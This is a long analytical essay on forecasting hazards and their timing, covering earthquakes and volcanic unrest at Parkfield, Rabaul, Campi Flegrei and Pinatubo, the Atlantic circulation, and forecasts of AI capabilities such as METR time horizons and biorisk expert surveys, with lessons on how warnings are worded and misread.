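The timing of earthquakes at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, seemed regular enough to predict. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. In 1985, seismologists predicted the next one for around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. Scientists covered the area with instruments, but the earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

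The Parkfield earthquake was about the expected size and on the expected stretch of fault. The seismologists would have been right if they had predicted another such earthquake within 50 years of the last. But they predicted it by 1993, and it came later, so their prediction counts as a false alarm.

The range was too narrow for the data behind it. Six earthquakes give only five intervals, of about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The seismologists treated the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come about ten years early, which made the rest look regular. With all five intervals left unadjusted, the usual formula for predicting the next value from a small sample gives a 95% range from 1966 itself to about 2010. That range would have been of little use for planning an experiment, but it included the year the next earthquake happened.

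Parkfield also shows where the updating rule can mislead. By 1993, 95% of the predicted distribution had passed without the earthquake. A forecaster who had started with p at 0.95 and applied the rule mechanically would have cut it to 0.49. But nobody had reason to think that the fault had stopped moving. The forecaster should instead have concluded that F was wrong and widened it before changing p. The rule holds F fixed, so the forecaster has to judge separately whether a long wait is evidence against the hazard or against the timetable.

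### Rabaul

The same difficulty arose at Rabaul, where a town of many thousands of people stood inside the caldera. From 1983, earthquakes and rising ground led the authorities to put the town on alert, and for a time they thought an eruption might be only months away. The activity subsided in 1985, and the volcano did not erupt until September 1994, after about 27 hours of strong earthquakes.

The run-up therefore lasted either eleven years or a little over a day, depending on which signs one counts as the first clear ones. Kilburn and colleagues' argument that strain accumulates from one crisis to the next supports the longer figure, since it makes the unrest of the 1980s an early stage of the eruption. But a resident who waited for unmistakable signs had about a day. Recording only one of these figures in a database will mislead some users, so it is better to record both, the first for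 planning and the second for evacuation.

### Campi Flegrei

The unrest at Campi Flegrei, the caldera near Naples described earlier, has not yet led to an eruption. The ground rose by 1.70 metres between 1969 and 1972 and by 1.85 metres between 1982 and 1984. During the second rise, the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of the town of Pozzuoli. The ground then sank by about a metre until 2005, when it began to rise again.

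Bevilacqua, Patra and colleagues (2020), in *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement*, tried to date the end of this rise. They used sideways ground movement at 11 GPS stations from 2011 to March 2020, and added random noise to the extrapolation so that it would give a probability for each year. Three of the stations show how far the results differed:

| Station | Failure by 2025 | By 2030 | Within 25 years |
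|---|---|---|---|
| ACAE | 36% | 64% | 94% |
| NISI | 12% | 40% | 81% |
| QUAR | 0% | 0.2% | 22% |

All three stations are on the same caldera, and the same method was used for each. The stations that had moved furthest gave the earliest dates. A forecaster who used only ACAE would have had a neat distribution with a stated uncertainty, and would not have known that the data from another station implied failure decades later. A forecaster with no reason to prefer one station could average the estimates from all 11, which gives a 17% probability of failure by 2025, 40% by 2030 and 78% within 25 years.

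These are still values of F, because the extrapolation assumes that failure will occur. Bevilacqua and colleagues also call it speculative to interpret "failure" as an eruption. They excluded three further stations where the movement was not clearly accelerating. This is reasonable because the method needs acceleration, but it removes some of the evidence that failure may not occur.

The five years have passed without an eruption. If failure is certain to come eventually, the ACAE figures now give a 44% chance of it by 2030, down from 64%. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that failure would ever come would now put that chance at 39%, and the chance of failure by 2030 at about 17%, down from 32%.

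The volcano's unrest has continued in the meantime. On 31 July 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck about 3 kilometres below the caldera. Reuters' *Magnitude 4.7 quake strikes near Italy’s Naples, causing outages and damage* (2026) reported power cuts and suspended trains. Xinhua's *Italy's civil protection says Naples-area quake injures 26* (2026) added that the earthquake was the strongest there in 40 years and that about 300 people had to leave their homes.

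The ground at the Campi Flegrei caldera rose about 34 centimetres between January 2025 and the end of November 2026, according to the Osservatorio Vesuviano's weekly bulletin, *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026). It had risen by about 10 millimetres a month since February 2026, which implies about 18 millimetres a month before then, so the uplift has slowed by almost half. The July earthquake did not change the pattern of uplift. Carbon dioxide emissions had increased in one area, and the observatory recorded 102 small earthquakes in the last week of November. It saw no sign of a significant change in the short term.

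The failure forecast method cannot extrapolate an eruption date from a slowing rise. The slowing is mildly reassuring about the next few weeks, but it is little guide to the next 20 years, since the caldera has paused before. A sensible forecast for Campi Flegrei probably combines a substantial probability p of eruption over decades with a low monthly hazard, and revises both if the uplift accelerates.

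### The Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep north-western Europe mild. Many think that enough warming and fresh meltwater could make it collapse. In 2023, Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that, if emissions continued on their current course, the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

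Like Voight's, their method looks for signs that a system is close to giving way. A system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens instead used sea surface temperatures in the North Atlantic since 1870. They found that both signs had strengthened, fitted a simple model of a system approaching a tipping point, and extended the trend to the point where the circulation would lose stability.

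Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that historical data could not support such a date. The extrapolation assumes that the system will keep approaching its tipping point as the simple model describes. The temperature of one patch of ocean may be a poor guide to the whole circulation. The early records also have large gaps, and the statistical methods researchers use to fill them can change the size of the fluctuations. When Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and how they handled it, the estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065.

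The two ranges differ so much because the Ditlevsens' 70 years cover the noise around their model, assuming that the model and the temperature record are right, while Ben-Yami and colleagues also let the record and the choice of substitute vary. Likewise, the spread between Bevilacqua and colleagues' GPS stations was larger than one would expect from any single station.

The critics have the better case on the date, because an estimate that can move by thousands of years when the dataset changes can't establish when the circulation will tip. But they argued this even on the assumption that a tipping point is approaching, and they did not conclude that the circulation is safe. A government that heard only "the 2057 forecast was wrong" or "scientists can't agree on the date" would have learned nothing about p.

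### Setting the width

A range for F should therefore start with the scatter among past cases, then widen because there are few of them, and widen again because the method may be wrong. Statistical software handles the scatter and the small sample fairly well. To account for possible errors in the method, the forecaster has to try other data and other methods and include the differing results in the final range, as a forecaster at Campi Flegrei would by using all 11 stations instead of only the one whose data fit best.

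A wide estimate can still be useful, depending on what people need it for. In 1978, the geologists Crandell and Mullineaux drew on earlier mapping of old eruption deposits to judge what Mount St. Helens, then quiet, might do next. Poland and Anderson, in *Partly Cloudy With a Chance of Lava Flows*, quote their forecast that an eruption was likely within 100 years, and "perhaps even before the end of this century". The volcano erupted two years later. The forecast was too wide to time an evacuation, but it was enough to justify hazard maps and planning.

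## How forecasts of AI timing have turned out

Mount St. Helens erupted near the start of a forecast window that could have lasted a century. Some AI capabilities have also arrived sooner than forecasters expected, and the clearest case was in biology. In 2025, specialists gave a usable estimate of how a certain AI capability would affect the risk of an epidemic, but they expected the capability to arrive more than five years later than it did.

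### The biology survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had gained a particular capability by early 2026.

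The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

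Most of the experts expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. The survey paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the best virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. An earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median virologist, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Matching the best team is harder, and the respondents may not have known about the Gemini result, but AI went from beating the median virologist to matching the best team in 14 months.

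The conditional estimate survived this mistake because it did not depend on the date. Suppose an expert gives the capability a 5% chance of arriving by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5% with it and 0.24% without it. The overall risk is then

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% ≈ 0.3%

When the capability arrives, the expert's figures imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the headline 0.3%, even though the expert's views on biology haven't changed. A reader who had seen only the 0.3% could not have made that correction.

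Whether 1.5% was a good estimate is another matter. Even if it were exactly right for every year, there would be an 86% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, so experience will not settle the question soon. A later trial also casts some doubt on it. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. As Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters had predicted the results beforehand:

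| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. But a 95% range for the AI group's success rate reaches only about 13%, less than half the median forecast. These forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory, whereas the earlier experts had expected AI progress on a written test to be much slower than it was.

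The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. By the time of the second survey, AI had met the virology condition that forecasters in the first had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the median forecaster again put the 2028 risk at 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered it to 0.2%. The panels were different, so individual forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, experts may find it easier to say that a capability would raise a risk fivefold than to accept the higher figure once the capability exists.

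### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend for dating future AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task:

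chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's 50% *time horizon*, and b sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, that chance is one half. If b is 1, tasks must be a quarter as long as H for the model to succeed 80% of the time.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do whatever an office worker does in two hours. Nor does it mean that the AI can work unattended for that long. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

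To extrapolate, a forecaster assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the present horizon and d the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a range from 107 to 161 days. The longer trend from 2019 gave 196 days, and models since 2024 alone gave 89. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. Starting from there, the three trends lead to quite different dates for a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of human work:

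| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 2.6 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 37 hours (26–57) | 1.8 years (1.4–2.2) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1.2 years |

The dates range from February 2027 to July 2028. The choice of which years to fit shifts the dates more than the published error range around the middle trend does. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to about twelve, which adds another nine months of uncertainty at 131 days per doubling.

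In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* tested one weakness in METR's method, which treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people, however, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope of the trend, but it does change the date at which a model reaches a given horizon.

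Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, so some of the rapid progress since then may come from crossing that range. If so, a doubling time of 131 days would be too short for longer tasks.

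### When the measure runs out

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December.

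METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. That is wider than Cotra's range for the end of the year, which ran from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th. The forecast was too narrow to cover even the uncertainty in measurement. METR's range was so wide because its tasks were saturated, with Opus 4.6 able to solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

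METR released a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

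AI models can go from near zero to a top score on a new test within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The near-zero scores in March had given forecasters no trend to extrapolate. A forecast that AI would "solve" the test by the end of 2026 would now be right or wrong depending on the setup, unless the forecast had named one.

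### A sudden bend in the trend

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Unlike a test score, it isn't capped at 100% correct. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. They show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

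Anyone extending the first line would have expected a further fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but it takes less than eight months on the second line. The earlier data showed no sign of the change, and the usual error range around the first line would not have allowed for it, because it is calculated on the assumption that the line continues.

The future pace depends on why the trend sped up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw proposes a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should drop again when the backlog is used up. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the pace may hold or increase. A forecaster who finds the two explanations equally likely, and assumes either the old rate or the new one will apply,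 should expect the next fall of 0.1 to take either four and a half years at the old rate or eight months at the new one. A single forecast of about two and a half years, midway between them, would be wrong under either explanation.

The bend may also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test data are limited and that its models have not all split text into units the same way.

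Loss also leaves out much of the progress in AI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same distinction between loss and capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models went from handling tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours.

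### How forecasters changed their dates

In 2025, some forecasters moved their dates later. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. In January 2026, METR introduced new tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. This was still well short of eight, but it meant that progress in the summer of 2025 had been faster than it looked. Within weeks of the correction, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

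By November 2026, forecasts were moving strongly towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecast earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had also brought its date forward. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

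| Forecaster | Event | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029, from the author who expected it soonest | Likely in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 |

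The rows describe different events, and Patel's earlier and later statements do not quite match either, so nobody should average the dates.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence was METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, published five days earlier in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

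nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers another reading. OpenAI's models doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one doubling, and the second may simply be the first arriving late. The difference matters a lot for dates. Suppose that six years of progress at the old pace separate today's models from some threshold. If the pace has doubled once and stays there, the wait is three years. If it has doubled and goes on doubling every year, the wait is about 19 months.

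### The case for later dates

In a debate Patel hosted on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If no such AI has appeared by 2029, that will be some evidence for Erdil's forecast, but that outcome has a fair chance under either forecast.

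Results from ordinary work give the later dates some support. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six leading models on tasks its own staff do, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with OpenAI's figures for research inside the company. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the internal one.

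A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved as fast as it does on METR's tests, doubling every 131 days, it would be about 22 months behind. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly, in which case the delay will grow. But part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because the factor of 33 compares an inferred horizon with one that OpenAI measured using its own method.

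In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) disagree more fundamentally with the short forecasts. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the timing of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. They would expect the rapid gains in mathematics that moved Patel so much, because mathematics is checkable. Their position would be hard to defend if open-ended work caught up quickly, or if organisations reorganised themselves around AI within a year or two.

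### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasts of test scores have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The virology experts' predicted date was more than five years too late, and Cotra's forecast looked out of date in under two months, even after an adjustment for faster progress. Greenblatt's fast case for 2025 is an exception. Forecasts of practical results have tended to overestimate progress, as in the Active Site trial, and Naam's comparison suggests that people who infer real-world ability from test trends make a similar mistake.

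The November revisions show that forecasters changed their minds, but not yet that their earlier forecasts were wrong, because neither the old dates nor the new ones have arrived. The revisions also aren't independent, because the forecasters were all reacting to the same few months of news. And people who change their minds dramatically are more likely to write about it.

Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. For test scores, that probably means forecasting dates somewhat earlier than the long-run trend implies, with a wider range on both sides. The same correction does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work or running a company, and it would have made the forecasts for the Active Site trial worse. A warning about harm needs forecasts of both test scores and practical work, so forecasters have to adjust each step of an event tree separately.

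### Agreement on what is coming

Erdil and the AI Futures Project differ by more than a decade on dates, but both expect AI to be able to do nearly all human work eventually. With an outer time limit of 2060, they would probably give fairly similar values of p and disagree mostly about F. With a limit of 2028, they disagree about p as well. Kapoor and colleagues also expect more capable models but disagree with both about what happens after that. They do not assume that automated AI research ends in superintelligence, so changing the dates would not resolve the disagreement.

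The biology forecasters agreed even less about the size of the danger. They broadly accepted that an outbreak would become more likely if AI gave novices more help in the laboratory. The median estimate rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. But in the first round, the middle half of their estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range became much narrower after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from differences in information.

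## Writing the warning: alert levels with and without dates

A forecaster with good estimates of p and F still has to put them into words that a mayor or a hospital's IT manager will understand as intended. The scientists who warned of Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 saved thousands of lives, but many people misread their warnings, and the scientists later explained what they would change.

### From the memo to the gas readings

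Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had no eruption on record. On 16 July 1990 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 kilometres away. A few weeks later some Aetas, the indigenous people who lived on the volcano, and a Catholic nun, Sister Emma Fondevilla, reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) sent a team, which found steam where it was normal and attributed the landslide to aftershocks and heavy rain. On 6 August PHIVOLCS sent local officials a memo with the preliminary finding that the phenomenon "is not related with any volcanic activity". The memo reassured residents, although they kept feeling earthquakes for weeks.

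In *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, their own account of the crisis, Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues leave open whether the team was right. Wolfe and Hoblitt, in *Overview of the Eruptions*, think with hindsight that the landslide and steam may have been signs of the volcano reawakening. Either way, the memo went further than its evidence. In it, the team fairly reported seeing no signs of an approaching eruption, but a short visit to a volcano with no instruments on it could not rule out a volcanic cause.

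Villagers felt earthquakes again from 15 March 1991. On 2 April, steam explosions opened a line of vents 1.5 kilometres long near the summit, and Sister Emma went back to PHIVOLCS the next day. A portable seismograph then recorded more than 200 small earthquakes in 24 hours. PHIVOLCS could not tell whether magma or only hot groundwater was responsible, but it recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit, and about 5,000 Aetas left. A USGS team joined PHIVOLCS on 23 April.

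On 13 May, scientists measured about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day from a helicopter whose rotor badly disturbed their instrument. By 28 May the figure was above 5,000, and they concluded that magma was rising. (They later saw another possible reason for the increase. Heat may have boiled away groundwater that had been absorbing the gas.) During this period, a colleague overseas who had seen only earthquake records faxed advice that the swarm was "not very dangerous". Punongbayan and colleagues had the gas readings and set the advice aside. They think the advice could have been disastrous without those readings, because people in the Philippines often defer to foreign experts.

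Through May the team did not know whether or when Pinatubo would erupt. Radiocarbon dates suggested that it erupted every 500 to 1,000 years, most recently about 500 years earlier, and every past eruption the geologists could recognise had been big. They told officials about the uncertainty, and added that if the volcano did erupt, the eruption would almost certainly be large.

On 17 May the scientists showed an event tree covering the next year to the head of the civil defence office and the commanders of Clark Air Base, an American base within 25 kilometres of the summit. The officials seemed to understand it, but the scientists thought it was too technical for most people and worried that its subjective numbers made them look better informed than they were. The scientists never learned whether anyone used it.

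### Five levels

For everybody else there was a scale of five alert levels, which PHIVOLCS introduced on 13 May. Its ancestry went back to Rabaul, where John Tomblin had suggested a scheme in the early 1980s. In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t*, Newhall recalls that it took the 1989–90 eruption of Redoubt in Alaska to push him and other reluctant scientists into reducing their message to levels at all. The table gives the meaning of each level in 1991 and after a revision in December 1992, with the technical terms simplified:

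| Level | Typical signs | Meaning from 13 May 1991 | Meaning from 9 December 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quiet | No eruption in the foreseeable future | Unchanged |
| 1 | Slight unrest | Magma, a fault or hot water is disturbing the volcano, but no eruption is imminent | Unchanged |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Magma has probably moved in and could eventually erupt | Unchanged |
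| 3 | Strong unrest, with faster ground movement and more gas | If unrest keeps increasing, "eruption possible within 2 weeks" | Eruption possible, probably within days to weeks |
| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous shaking or many earthquakes of a type linked to moving fluids | "Eruption possible within 24 hours" | Large explosive eruption likely, and possible within hours to days |
| 5 | Eruption | Eruption in progress | Large explosive eruption in progress |

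After activity dropped, the scheme also required PHIVOLCS to wait a week before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from Level 3 to Level 2. A lull may be the most dangerous moment, because earthquakes can stop when magma is already so close to the surface that it no longer has to break rock.

### June 1991

A lull of this kind came almost at once, when sulphur dioxide emissions fell to 1,800 tonnes a day on 30 May, 1,300 on 3 June and 260 on 5 June. The scientists feared that the top of the rising magma had sealed the cracks through which gas had been escaping, and that pressure was building underneath. A more hopeful reading was that the magma had stalled.

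The scientists had discussed Level 3 on the evening of 3 June but held off, because Pinatubo had been "teasing" them for weeks. They raised the alert to Level 3 on 5 June, partly because of a false report of new lava. Level 4 followed on 7 June, and the next morning observers found a small dome of lava. On 9 June a field team mistook a low ash cloud for a pyroclastic flow, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5. Newhall writes that some of the scientists thought this premature, though the mistake persuaded more people to leave before the large explosions began.

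| Date | Alert level | Recommended evacuation radius | People who had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None yet | 10 km | About 5,000 |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 Aetas moved into camps |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side | – |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km all round | About 25,000 |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | At least 45,000 in camps, and 14,500 from Clark |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | More than 60,000 in all |

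(Accounts differ about the 20-kilometre zone. PHIVOLCS's survey team dates the whole of it to 7 June.)

The first large explosion came at 8.51 a.m. on 12 June and sent ash at least 19 kilometres up. The main eruption, the world's largest in more than half a century, began early in the afternoon of 15 June, during a typhoon. It lasted about nine hours, and the summit collapsed into a crater 2.5 kilometres wide.

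Punongbayan and colleagues put the deaths at 200 to 300 (Newhall's later figure is about 400) and estimate that more than 20,000 of those who fled would certainly have died if they had stayed. Pyroclastic flows covered nearly the same area as the team's hazard map showed, and killed only some tens of people. Most of the dead, about 180, were killed by roofs that collapsed under ash soaked with typhoon rain. The scientists had forecast the ash but treated it as a nuisance, so the deadliest failure in the warnings was in judging how the eruption would harm people, and had little to do with its date.

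### What people thought "within 2 weeks" meant

The scientists used Level 3, "eruption possible within 2 weeks", to mean only that they could no longer rule out an eruption in that time, not to predict one. As unrest increased, each higher level gave people less assurance that the volcano would stay quiet for a stated period. Journalists and the public first thought the volcano would erupt two weeks after the warning. After the scientists explained, people concluded that it would erupt at some point during the two weeks.

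In the notation used earlier, the scientists meant that p × F(14), the chance of an eruption within 14 days, was no longer negligible. Under the first misreading, the eruption was certain to happen on day 14. Under the second, it was certain to happen within 14 days, so p × F(14) was equal to 1. Both misreadings are understandable, because the phrase fits a 5% chance as well as a 95% chance, and readers who need a probability will supply their own.

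Level 4 caused more trouble. When 24 hours had passed without an explosion, journalists and others complained that the "prediction" was wrong. One military commander thought it gave him 24 hours to evacuate Clark. The first large explosion came more than four days after the alert, so Level 4 was a false alarm if read as a forecast of an explosion within a day. It was correct if read as a forecast of any eruption, since the dome had appeared by the next morning. But the scientists meant "possible within 24 hours", which is true whether or not the volcano erupts. That is a serious weakness in a warning that people are supposed to check and learn to trust.

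Punongbayan and colleagues think the Pilipino *ma'aaring mangyari*, "might occur", would have been clearer than the English "possible". It probably would have helped, though it doesn't give a probability either.

The alert scheme also made no allowance for a sudden eruption. On 2 June Hoblitt warned colleagues that the volcano might erupt with little immediate warning beyond what it had already given, yet people who see a numbered scale may reasonably wait for the next level. The first large explosion did come with little immediate warning, but by then the alert was already at its highest level.

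The stated timing also depended on warnings arriving promptly. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, surveyed 234 residents of the danger zones within a month of the main eruptions. About a quarter had heard no warning before the first large explosion. Of the 86% who received an evacuation order, three in ten got it at least two days after officials issued it, so a 24-hour window would have been of little use to them. All but five people eventually left, though 23% delayed. Some thought the eruption would be too weak to reach them, and others had crops to harvest or no transport.

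### The trouble with Level 5

In July 1992 a new lava dome began to grow in the crater. Dome growth is technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS declared Level 5 and kept the alert there for almost five months. People living nearby couldn't see an eruption, but they could see explosions lower down, where rain and mudflows met the still-hot deposits of 1991. PHIVOLCS had to tell them that the alert wasn't about those explosions. Punongbayan and colleagues think the episode probably reduced the credibility they had earned the year before.

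It also caused some needless evacuations. PHIVOLCS wanted people to stay out of only the 10-kilometre zone, but one town council took Level 5 to mean a repeat of June 1991 and ordered villages outside that zone to evacuate. Tayag and colleagues found that 8% of the 130 people they surveyed between 10 and 20 kilometres from the summit had received an evacuation order in error. Around the same time, a popular radio announcer, citing PHIVOLCS, told listeners that Pinatubo would erupt within 72 hours. The alert scheme used that figure only for the wait before an alert could drop from Level 3 to Level 2.

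The December 1992 revision addressed both complaints. It reserved Level 5 for large explosive eruptions, as the scientists had always intended, and replaced "2 weeks" and "24 hours" with "days to weeks" and "hours to days". It also added the word "likely" to Level 4, making it the first warning level to indicate, at least roughly, whether an eruption would happen.

Looking back, Punongbayan and colleagues would include less about time windows in the scheme and more about the difference between small and large eruptions. They also think they worried too much about overstating the hazard and too little about speeding up preparations. They had kept all but a short clip of a frightening video of volcanic disasters off television, and later wished they had asked for airtime. They became confident of an eruption only on 6 June, six days before the first large explosion.

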